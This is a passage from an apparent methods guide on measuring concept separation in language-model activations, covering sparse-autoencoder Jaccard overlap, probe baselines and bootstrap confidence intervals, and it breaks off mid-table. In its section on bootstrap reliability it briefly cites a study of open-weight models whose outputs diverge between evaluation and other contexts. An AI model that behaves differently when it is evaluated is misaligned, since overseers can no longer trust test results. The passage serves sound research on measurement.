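Jaccard overlap compares the lists of active features that a sparse autoencoder produces. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) takes the activation at the last token of a text $s$ and defines the active set as all features above zero, $F(s) = \{i : f_i(s) > 0\}$. The Jaccard overlap of two texts is

$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

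To compare two categories, a researcher can pool the texts in each category and form a set of every feature that is active in at least one of them. An overlap of 0 then means the categories share no active features, and an overlap of 1 means their sets are identical.

Suppose two texts have these feature activations:

| Feature | Abstract text | Concrete text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 |
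| 3 | 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 |

Features 2, 3 and 5 are active in both texts and all six are active in at least one, so the overlap is 3/6 = 0.5. If only activations above 5 count, five features are active in at least one text but only feature 5 is active in both, so the overlap is 0.2. If only activations above 10 count, the overlap is 0. Raising the threshold lowers the overlap here because the weak activations belong mostly to features that the texts share. If they had belonged to features active in only one text, the overlap would have gone up.

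This threshold has no natural value. The LessWrong post used 5.0 to pick out features specific to one kind of text, a choice its author calls somewhat arbitrary. Zero is less arbitrary for JumpReLU autoencoders, including those in Gemma Scope, because each feature has its own learned threshold and outputs exactly zero below it. Repeating the calculation at several thresholds is still worthwhile to see whether the conclusion changes.

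The overlap measure also ignores how much more strongly a feature activates in one text than in the other. In the example, Feature 2 counts as common to both texts although it is 15 times stronger in one of them. The overlap at a threshold of zero is 0.5, while the cosine similarity of the two lists of activations is only 0.07. *Beyond a Bag of Features* compared both measures with human conceptual structure and found a similar pattern with each, but the agreement was weaker for overlap than for cosine similarity.

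The same overlap value can also describe different situations. If one text has 90 active features and all of them are among another text's 270, the overlap is 0.33. Two texts with 100 active features each, 50 of them shared, have the same overlap. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which compares prompts before and after an edit, therefore also reports the share of features active after the edit that were not active before, and the share of features active before the edit that are no longer active. If the 90-feature text is the one before the edit, these shares are 67 and 0 percent in the first example. Both are 50 percent in the second.

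### Jaccard overlap and the number of texts

A pooled feature set can only grow as texts are added, and the features added later are mostly rare. This problem affects none of the earlier measures to the same degree. Adding texts makes estimates of d-prime or AUROC on held-out texts more precise, but does not push them steadily towards a different value.

A small model of the process makes the size of the effect clear. Suppose that an autoencoder has 20 features that are active in every text. Another 50 are active in half the abstract texts and never in concrete ones, and 50 more are active in half the concrete texts and never in abstract ones. Finally, 1,000 rare features are each active in 1 percent of all texts, whatever the category. An average text then has 55 active features, which is realistic: *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the release note for the Gemma 3 autoencoders, recommends versions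 with about 30 to 60 for most users. A feature with probability $p$ per text enters the pooled set of $n$ texts with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$, which gives these expected counts:

| Texts per category | Features active in both | Features active in either | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 29 | 302 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 176 | 754 | 0.23 |
| 140 | 590 | 1,060 | 0.56 |

The overlap falls at first because the category-specific features enlarge the union and each rare feature has usually appeared in only one category. It rises later because most of the rare features have by then appeared in both. The difference between the categories is the same in every row. If each rare feature had belonged to only one category, for instance because it responded to a topic found only there, the overlap would have kept falling.

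In the experiments on Gemma 3 270M, the overlap was 0.154 for 20 bare words, ten per category, and 0.325 for about 280 Wikipedia sentences. The higher value could reflect weaker separation in natural text, but some or all of the rise might come from the larger number of texts. In the model above, going from 10 to 140 texts per category raises the overlap from 0.10 to 0.56 with no loss of separation, though nobody knows how closely the real features follow such a model. Averaging the overlap over repeated draws of ten sentences per category would make the two values comparable.

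The extreme case is saturation, where both sets contain nearly every feature that can be active. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) found an average overlap of 0.906 between tasks, but only 50 of the autoencoder's 4,096 features were ever active, and each task's set pooled many messages. According to the paper, saturation and unequal sample counts may have inflated the figure.

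There are ways to reduce the dependence on sample size. One is to compute the overlap for pairs of single texts and average it, which gives 0.22 in the model however many texts there are. Another is to count a feature only if it is active in at least 10 percent of a category's texts. With 140 texts per category this removes practically all of the rare features, leaving 20 out of 120, or 0.17. With ten texts it removes nothing, because one appearance in ten is already 10 percent. A weighted version replaces membership with frequency:

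$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)}{\sum_i \max(p_i, q_i)}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of texts in each category in which feature $i$ is active. In the model it settles at 30/80, or 0.375, as texts are added. With few texts it comes out lower, because chance differences in how often the rare features appear look like differences between the categories.

### Scores that use whole distributions

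Even a frequency-weighted overlap treats a feature as either on or off in each text. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, argue that this misses features that are active for several concepts but at clearly different strengths. Their concept separability score compares the full distribution of a feature's activations under each concept. For $k$ concepts with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_k$ and average distribution $M$, it is

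$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(P_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits. The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and $D$ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The score for a layer is the average of $D$ over its features.

Suppose a feature is active in every text. It is strongly active in 90 percent of abstract texts and weakly active in the rest, and these proportions are reversed for concrete texts. Under Jaccard overlap, the feature counts as common to both categories. The average of the two distributions is half strong and half weak, so its entropy is 1 bit, while each category's own distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits. $D$ is the square root of the difference, $\sqrt{1 - 0.47} = \sqrt{0.53}$, or about 0.73.

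Fereidouni and colleagues applied the score to Gemma 2 2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1. For news articles in four categories, the average score in Gemma was 0.366 for the model's own coordinates, 0.650 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.709 for one with about 65,000. This comparison wouldn't be possible with a plain overlap of all active units, because every coordinate in the original model is active on every input. When the score was higher, methods that remove a concept by partly suppressing its activations did less damage to the other concepts (correlation 0.77).

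The score gives a feature the maximum of 1 whenever all its activations come from one concept, so a feature that is active in a single text counts as perfectly separated. Autoencoders have many rare features, so this may explain part of their advantage. Fereidouni and colleagues exclude features active in under 10 percent of a concept's texts from their suppression experiments, but the score itself has no such cutoff. Estimating whole distributions also takes a lot of data, and they had 120,000 training articles for the news task. With ten texts per category and narrow histogram bins, nearly every activation would fall in its own bin, and even identical distributions would appear far apart.

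### Matching the measure to the question

A researcher who wants to detect a concept in individual texts needs AUROC on those texts, plus either accuracy at a threshold set in advance or the detection rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate. D-prime is a useful addition when AUROC is at its ceiling.

A researcher may instead want to know whether a model represents two categories differently on average. The difference of means, with an estimate of its uncertainty, is enough for that, and the difference can be clear even when single texts are hard to classify. For example, if the means differ by 3 and the standard deviation is 3, d-prime for single texts is 1 and AUROC is 0.76. Averaging the scores of nine independent texts reduces the standard deviation to 1, which raises d-prime to 3 and AUROC to 0.98.

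Low Jaccard overlap between two categories means that different features are active for each, but it doesn't establish that the same features separate the categories in two kinds of text. To test that, the researcher has to compare the abstract sets from the two conditions, where high overlap indicates stability. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* makes this comparison using sentences that differ in one respect at a time, such as the same Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and Latin script.

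Two forms of the same topic can share few features even when those features clearly separate each form from unrelated texts. In the LessWrong post, the features most specific to one form of a topic, such as a sum written in symbols, were rarely the same as those for another form, such as the sum in words. Their average overlap was 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 9B. Yet single features separated their own kind of text from unrelated texts by an average of 5.1 and 7.2 standard deviations, respectively. The author had picked these features for being selective, which explains some of the separation, but the low overlap shows that they mostly tracked the form of the text.

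No measure can make up for a surface cue that differs between the two categories of text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) ranked the features of Gemma 3 4B by how well they separated reasoning from other text, using a standardised difference of means, AUROC and the ratio of how often each feature was active in the two kinds of text. The top 100 features were largely the same under all three measures. Under each measure, particular words or short stretches of context explained the great majority of these features.

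## Choosing baselines

An AUROC of 0.9 or an overlap of 0.32 means little without a baseline, which is the value the same measure takes when the concept is absent or the direction can't be detecting it. The simplest baseline is chance, but on the texts used to find the direction, chance alone often gives perfect separation.

### Why perfect separation can mean nothing

A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 explains why. Take $p$ points in a space of $N$ dimensions, in general position, which means that every set of $N$ or fewer points is linearly independent. There are $2^p$ ways to give each point one of two labels. The number of these labellings that a plane through the origin can separate without error is

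$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

*Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967) traces the underlying geometry to the 19th-century mathematician Schläfli. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If a plane that separates the existing points can also pass through the new one, tilting it slightly can put the new point in either category, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise, there is still only one labelling. Forcing the plane through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p, N-1)$ labellings double, and $C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$. Repeating this step gives the sum above.

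With a threshold, a probe's plane doesn't have to pass through the origin, which counts as one extra dimension. For four points on a sheet of paper, $N$ is therefore 3, and a straight line can separate $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$ of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the labellings in which neighbouring corners always have different labels.

When there are no more points than dimensions, the sum covers every term and $C(p, N) = 2^p$, so a plane can separate the points under every labelling. Twenty texts in general position in a space of several hundred dimensions have 1,048,576 possible labellings, and for each one, some direction splits the texts perfectly. The share of separable labellings falls to one half at $2N$ points, or about 8,200 texts for 4,096-dimensional activations.

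Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also asked what the training points imply about a new one. He called a new point ambiguous if two error-free planes put it on opposite sides. With no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, so the training labels alone don't determine its class. In practice, it helps that real categories tend to cluster and that training methods tend to place the plane midway between the clusters. Cover left out both factors, and only testing on held-out texts can show whether they help enough in a particular case.

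The difference of means has the same weakness. Suppose the activations are pure noise, with 4,096 independent coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 1. With ten texts per category, the category averages differ by chance, and the distance between them is about $\sqrt{2 \times 4096 / 10} \approx 29$. The standard deviation along the line between them is still about 1, so d-prime is about 29 on those texts but averages 0 on new ones. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, but even noise spread equally over 100 directions would give a d-prime of about 4.5 and an AUROC above 0.999 on the original texts.

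Held-out scores remove this problem but leave many other explanations for separation. Each baseline tests a different one:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | chance, or a leak from the test texts into the analysis | any real difference between the texts, including surface cues |
| Control task | the probe memorises a label for each word | cues that carry over to new words |
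| Random directions | almost any direction would separate the texts | any systematic difference other than the concept |
| Unrelated category pairs | any two groups of texts would separate as well | cues peculiar to the categories of interest |
| Two halves of one category | low overlap reflects variety within a category or too few texts | any difference between the categories, including surface cues |
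| Classifier on the words alone | particular words or spellings reveal the label | word meaning, word order and style |
| Static token embeddings | the meanings of individual words are enough | cues in the context |
| Random weights | the texts and the architecture are enough, without training | surface cues that training makes easier to read |

### Shuffled labels

To see what an analysis yields by chance, the researcher shuffles the labels among the words, fits a new direction, scores the held-out texts, and repeats this many times. The shuffle has to move whole words, so that all the sentences containing "limestone" still share a label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a p-value for tests of this kind,

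$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where $B$ is the number of shuffles and $k$ is the number that do at least as well as the real labels. If 4 shuffles out of 999 do, $p$ is 0.005. With only 20 shuffles, $p$ can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048.

In a 2009 experiment, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. Picking the best layer of a model can produce the same error. With 20 held-out texts, chance accuracy has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so if 32 independent layers were all guessing, the best would average about 73 percent. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller. Each shuffle of the labels should still repeat the choice of layer and every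 other choice that used the labels.

Shuffling the labels breaks every link between text and label, including those through surface cues. If every abstract word appears in the debate frame and every concrete word in the components frame, the frames alone will make the real labels outscore nearly all the shuffled ones.

A restricted shuffle can test for such a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when transplanted. Activations from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position. One of the paper's controls shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other link between activations and labels. Probes trained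 on the unshuffled labels scored higher than that control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, with an average gain in AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher using several frames could likewise shuffle labels within each frame, provided that both categories occur in every frame.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by storing a separate answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could gain this way. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each distinct word, in proportion to how common the tags are, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations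 to predict the random tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large nonlinear one learns the random tags nearly as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the activations. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

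A control task gives each word a random tag, which a probe can learn only for words in its training set. If the training and test sets share no words, as they should in a study of abstract and concrete words, the control score falls to chance and selectivity is just held-out accuracy above chance. Because each word has a single abstractness rating, a control task for these ratings is also nearly the same as shuffling the labels among the words. Control tasks are most useful when the test words also appear in training and a word usually has the same label each time, as with parts of speech.

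Several researchers have criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by memorising each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This avoids having to tune the probe's settings until it is selective.

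*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. The paper's prompting method scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap made it the least selective of the methods compared, while the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't carry the answers to a random task. The objection seems right, since a given word always gets the same random tag, and activations carry much information about which word the model has read.

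*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used selectivity to track 12 properties of words and sentences during the training of two Pythia models. The control labels had the same distribution as the real ones, so that a difference in chance level wouldn't be mistaken for selectivity.

### Random directions and unrelated categories

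Researchers often compare a concept direction with random directions. One such comparison used Llama-2-7b-chat and the Utility dataset, which contains pairs of short scenarios that differ in pleasantness, such as forgetting a mask when visiting a pet store and forgetting one when visiting a nursing home. Logistic regression picked the more pleasant scenario with about 83 percent accuracy, while random directions reached about 60 percent in later layers. Subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love" gave a direction that reached about 78 percent without any training data. Logistic regression was therefore about 23 points more accurate than random directions, but only about 5 points more accurate than the two-word direction.

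A score of 60 percent is high for random directions, partly because the researchers had flipped directions where necessary so that they all pointed towards higher utility. A direction that would have scored 40 percent therefore scored 60. But flipping can't raise scores far above chance unless the random directions pick up some of the difference in utility. That difference may have been large along the few axes where the activations vary most, and those axes also dominate the scores along a random direction.

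Without such dominant axes, a random direction is a very weak baseline. Wang and colleagues use the fact that a random subspace with $k$ of a space's $d$ dimensions captures, on average, a share $k/d$ of whatever total they measure. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, one random direction captures on average 1/4,096 of the squared distance between two categories' averages, so its typical cosine with the line between those averages is 1/64. If the spread is the same in every direction and d-prime along that line is 3, d-prime along a typical random direction is about 0.05 and AUROC is 0.51. A direction for text length or for the sentence frame would also easily beat that, so beating random directions shows only that the texts differ systematically in some way.

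Directions fitted to unrelated category pairs are a harder baseline to beat, because the researcher fits them in the same way as the concept direction and each one captures a real difference between texts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used this baseline to study how further training changes a direction. He compared four base models with versions trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction from safe to unsafe requests turned by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees, which looks like a large change in how the models represent harmful requests.

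For comparison, Tsatsos built 38 control directions from the same prompts. Thirty-five came from splitting the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three came from whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. The control directions turned about as much as the safety direction, and the one for length turned further in every model family, so the change was not specific to safety. Random vectors could not have shown this because they have no counterpart in the second model.

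For abstract and concrete words, the control pairs could be foods and vehicles, sports terms and medical terms, or words from the two halves of the alphabet. Each pair needs the same number of words, the same frames and the same held-out test. If foods and vehicles have a d-prime of 4, a d-prime of 3.5 for abstract and concrete words is unremarkable, because groups of related words separate about that well anyway. The alphabetical split is a weaker comparison because the words in each half aren't related in meaning, but it can expose a direction that responds to spelling.

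### Two halves of one category

Jaccard overlap has no fixed chance level. The researcher estimates the overlap expected if the categories did not differ by randomly splitting the words of one category into two halves, computing the overlap between the halves, and averaging over many splits. The same procedure with held-out AUROC should give about 0.5, and a clear departure from that value suggests an error in the analysis.

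The feature counts used earlier to show the effect of sample size also show why this baseline is necessary. In that example, the categories share 20 constant features and 1,000 rare ones, and each has 50 of its own. The expected overlaps are:

| Texts per group | Between the categories | Between halves of one category |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 140 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The baseline rises along with the overlap between the categories, so sample size accounts for most of the increase in overlap. The gap between the columns also shrinks, from 0.21 to 0.07, because the rare features outnumber the ones that distinguish the categories. Subtracting the baseline therefore doesn't make results from different sample sizes comparable, and the researcher still has to equalise the number of texts.

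The two comparisons also need groups of the same size. With 140 texts per category, each half has 70, so the comparison between categories should use random samples of 70. The split should keep all texts for a given word in the same half. If "limestone" sentences end up in both halves, the halves share features for limestone that an abstract and a concrete group could never share, and the baseline will be too high.

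### The words alone

A probe for harmful requests may only be responding to alarming words. According to Tsatsos's summary, *False Sense of Security* (2026) found that such probes relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Simple classifiers based on word counts did as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of text.

Tsatsos repeated the comparison on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. In one pair, the safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process and the unsafe one is about how to kill a person. He always held out a type of safe prompt together with the matching unsafe ones, so that neither classifier could learn their shared words in training. The best text classifier used sequences of three to five characters. He then trained classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, an independent set of 1,319 benign prompts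 that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts.

| | XSTest AUROC | OR-Bench AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probes in four base models | 0.878–0.931 | 0.669–0.840 |
| Best text classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 |

On XSTest, the probes in the four models beat the text classifier by 0.15, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.20. On OR-Bench, the margins were 0.11, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20, in the same order, so the second and third probes lost most of their advantage while the fourth kept nearly all of it. At their default thresholds, the probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign OR-Bench prompts, compared with at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions. They seem to respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful. A single test set would not have shown how much the margins vary, so the text classifier needs to be run alongside the probe on each new set.

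A gap between the probe's score and the text classifier's can still be misleading. A text classifier trained on a few hundred prompts has no information about words outside those prompts, while a language model has learned about them from its own training data. If "granite" appears only in the test set, a word-count classifier has no basis for classifying it. A probe can succeed because the model places "granite" near "limestone", even if the model never represents abstractness as such. If the text classifier also scores high, the test set can't show whether the probe relies on abstractness or on the same words as the classifier.

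### Static embeddings and random weights

Static token embeddings test how much of the separation comes from knowledge about individual words. A static embedding is a token's vector before any layer has processed it, so it is the same in every sentence. The researcher fits and tests a direction on these vectors with the same training and test words, averaging the vectors for words with several tokens, such as "limestone" in Gemma 3 270M. If the embeddings separate the categories as well as a middle layer does, the layers have added nothing that this test can detect. When the texts all end in the same word, the researcher has to average the embeddings of all the tokens in each text, because the last token's embedding is the same in every text.

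The embeddings alone can contain a lot of information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used Pythia-160m, a small open model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, and the raw embeddings explained about 45 percent of the variance. A probe on a middle layer would therefore need to explain more than 45 percent to support a claim that the layer "encodes geography."

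A model with random weights is a broader test. Its layers scramble the input without erasing it, so different words still produce different activations, which a linear probe can use. *Dead Salmons* argues that researchers should compare a trained model with randomised copies of the same architecture, because comparing it with guessing credits the model for structure that was already in the text. The paper tested this with 100 randomised models in each of three experiments.

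At every layer of BERT, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences better than guessing, with large effects, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised models. BERT's advantage over those models grew in later layers, so a larger test might have found a difference. For parts of speech, only the middle layers remained above the random baseline. The place-name experiment kept Pythia's embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. With those layers randomised, the explained variance fell from 45 percent to about 38 percent at the last layer, and the trained model's final layers were clearly better than the random ones.

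Randomising the whole model tests whether training contributed anything, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the layers add to what the embeddings contain. A third option in the paper, rotating the activations at random, is useless as a baseline for a linear direction because the difference of means rotates with the activations and d-prime stays exactly the same. Rotation is a sensible control for sparse autoencoder features because the autoencoder's directions stay fixed.

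A layer that doesn't beat a random model may still contain the information. As the paper points out for parts of speech, much of it is available from the tokens and survives the random layers. But if the layer doesn't beat the random model, we can't claim that the trained layers computed the information.

Some researchers would rather improve each method than add statistical tests. *Dead Salmons* replies that most improvements so far, including random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. Others judge an explanation by its usefulness in a concrete task, but the paper argues that a test of usefulness can also produce false findings if it has no baseline and no estimate of uncertainty. This second group is still partly right about detectors, because people who use a probe to catch harmful requests in new text may not care that a random network would have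 caught nearly as many. The comparison with a random network matters a great deal, however, to anyone who claims that the model has learned to represent abstractness. Even then, the paper calls beating a random network a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can do it.

### Reading an overlap of 0.32

If abstract and concrete words each have 100 active features, and the two sets have a Jaccard overlap of 0.32, they have about 48 features in common. In general, when two sets are the same size and their Jaccard overlap is $J$, the fraction of each set that also occurs in the other is $2J/(1+J)$.

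If two halves of the same category overlap by 0.35, they share about 52 features. If one half is replaced with words from the other category, the overlap falls to 0.32, a loss of only three or four shared features. The overlap is low mainly because the texts are varied or few, so 0.32 is not evidence of a strong difference between abstract and concrete words. To check for a small difference, which may still exist, the researcher can pool all the words, divide them at random into two groups many times, and see how often the overlap is 0.32 or lower.

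If the halves overlap by 0.70, they have about 82 features in common, and changing the category removes 34 of them. Neither variety within the categories nor the number of texts can explain such a large difference. Computing the baseline separately for each category is worthwhile, because an average of 0.70 could come from 0.55 for abstract words and 0.85 for concrete ones. The more varied category would then account for some of the gap.

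Even with the baseline of 0.70, the difference may not be about abstractness. If each category has its own frames, all 34 features could be responding to the frames. If the categories share frames, the next comparison is an unrelated pair of categories, such as foods and vehicles. If that pair also overlaps by 0.33, abstract and concrete words are no further apart than two ordinary subjects, and the overlap gives no particular reason to attribute the difference to abstractness.

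## Computing confidence intervals

An overlap of 0.32 comes from particular words in particular texts, and other choices would have given a different value. A confidence interval estimates how different it might have been. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. The researcher first has to decide what would change in such a repetition, because each answer calls for resampling a different unit:

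| What a repetition would change | What the researcher resamples | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The words | words, each with all its texts | the frames |
| The sentences | sentences within each word | the words |
| The frames | frames, each with all its words | the words |
| The words and the frames | both at once | the kind of text |

### Words as a sample

A claim about abstractness covers many words that the researcher never tested, so the confidence interval usually has to allow for how much the result could vary with a different choice of words. *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Clark, 1973) argued this about psychology, where experimenters treated their participants as a sample from a population but treated their words as fixed. A result could then be statistically significant and still depend on the particular words tested. The argument applies even more strongly to a single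 language model, because there are no participants to sample and the model gives the same activation each time it reads a text. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of texts.

Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, replied that psychologists don't need separate tests for participants and words if they control differences between words by matching or counterbalancing. Matching affects confidence intervals here too, because a researcher who has paired "freedom" with "kitchen" for length and frequency should resample the two words as a pair.

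Some linguists doubt that such statistics suit language. Kilgarriff (2005) points out that people don't choose words at random, so enough data will always reveal a significant difference, even between collections of text built to be equivalent. Koplenig (2019) argues that collections of natural text don't meet the sampling assumptions and that corpus linguists should give up significance tests. Kilgarriff's objection matters less for intervals than for tests, since an interval from 0.01 to 0.03 shows that a difference is tiny. Koplenig's objection applies to both, and a list of words that a researcher thought up is no better a sample than a corpus. Drawing the words at random from a published list of concreteness ratings helps, because the interval then at least describes that list.

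### Repeated words and the design effect

Sentences that share a word tend to have similar scores, so each extra sentence adds less information than a sentence with a new word. The design effect measures the loss. If $n$ sentences contain $m$ sentences per word, they carry as much information about the average score as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent sentences. The within-word correlation $r$ is the share of the variance within a category that comes from differences between words.

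With 280 sentences from 20 words, there are 14 sentences per word. If $r$ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 13 × 0.5 = 7.5, and the 280 sentences are worth about 37 independent ones. More sentences for the same words barely help:

| Words | Sentences per word | Total sentences | Equivalent independent sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 280 | 37 |
| 20 | 28 | 560 | 39 |
| 40 | 7 | 280 | 70 |
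| 280 | 1 | 280 | 280 |

However many sentences the researcher adds, 20 words can never be worth more than 20/0.5 = 40 independent sentences.

Suppose each category has ten words and 140 sentences, the standard deviation within each category is 1, and the category means differ by 1. Treating the sentences as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{2/140} = 0.12$ and an interval from 0.77 to 1.23. The correct standard error is about 2.7 times as large (a factor of $\sqrt{7.5}$), which gives an interval from 0.36 to 1.64.

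*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured the same problem in language model benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test that has several questions about each passage, standard errors that allowed for the grouping were 3.05 times the naive ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. MGSM contains 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and its ratio of 1.88 implies a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a question. The correlation varies a lot between datasets, so researchers have to estimate it from their own scores.

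### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by redrawing from the data at hand. The cluster bootstrap redraws whole words. For a direction fitted on other words, it has five steps:

1. Draw ten words with replacement from the ten abstract test words. Some words will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Do the same for the ten concrete test words.
3. Keep every text for each word drawn, and include the texts twice if the word came up twice.
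4. Compute d-prime or AUROC on the resulting texts.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the results, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

These steps keep the direction fixed, so the interval describes how well this direction would do on other test words. To make the interval also reflect the choice of training words, the researcher redraws those too and refits the direction each time. The researcher has to split the words into training and test sets before redrawing, because otherwise copies of a word such as "limestone" can end up in both sets.

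Resampling whole groups instead of individual items sometimes widens the interval only mildly. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, compares models on 1,200 pairs of proposals, in groups of six that share the same background literature. It reports that resampling groups made the intervals 11 to 27 percent wider than resampling pairs, while the models' most common ranking stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples.

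A hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the texts within each word. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) calls it more conservative than the cluster bootstrap because it also reflects random variation in the texts. But word averages already vary partly because of the sentences they are computed from, so the hierarchical bootstrap counts some of that variation twice. With 14 sentences per word and $r$ = 0.5, its intervals are only about 3 percent wider than the cluster bootstrap's.

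Both methods are unreliable with few words. With ten words per category, the percentile interval for a difference of means is roughly a tenth too narrow, because the bootstrap slightly underestimates the variance and ignores the uncertainty in that estimate. Rare outcomes also make the results less reliable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items, each with 84 model outputs. For one effect on harmful answers, the ordinary test gave p = 0.025 and the bootstrap test gave 0.18. The effect kept its sign in 99.5 percent of resamples, but some resamples contained almost no variation in harmful answers, which made their standard errors unstable. The paper keeps 0.025 as its main result. Because two defensible methods differ this much on 20 items, it seems safer to treat the size of the effect as unsettled.

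Sentence templates are usually even scarcer than words. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) resamples templates and then the items within them, but because it has only three or four templates, it also reports intervals from resampling only the items. With three templates, one resample in nine consists of a single template drawn three times. When there are so few, showing the result for each template separately is more informative than an interval.

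When every word appears in every frame, the researcher can resample both words and frames and keep all their combinations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) does this with 20 secret words and two kinds of prompt, and counts how often each comparison between methods favors the same method.

### Shuffling labels across words

Comparing the real labels with shuffled ones, as in the shuffled-label baseline, is a permutation test of whether the categories differ at all.

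Shuffling sentences instead of words makes the test far too lenient. In the example with 14 sentences per word, the spread of the shuffled differences would be too small by a factor of 2.7. Even if abstract and concrete words had the same average score in general, a test at the 5 percent level would report a difference about 47 percent of the time, because the two lists contain different words.

Very short word lists limit how small the p-value can get. With three words per category, there are 20 ways to assign the labels. Jaccard overlap doesn't change when the two categories swap names, so the real assignment always ties with its swapped version, and p can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. With four words per category, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03. With ten, there are 184,756 assignments, and the limit is too small to matter for a single test.

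### Comparing two conditions

Researchers often test whether separation is lower in natural sentences than in a shared frame by computing a confidence interval for each condition and checking whether the two overlap. This check is too strict even when the two estimates are independent. If two 95 percent intervals of equal width just touch, the difference between the estimates is 2.8 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.006.

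The check is much worse when both conditions use the same words, because some words are easy to classify in both. Suppose five abstract words have the following AUROCs against the same concrete words:

| Word | Shared frame | Natural sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| justice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| freedom | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
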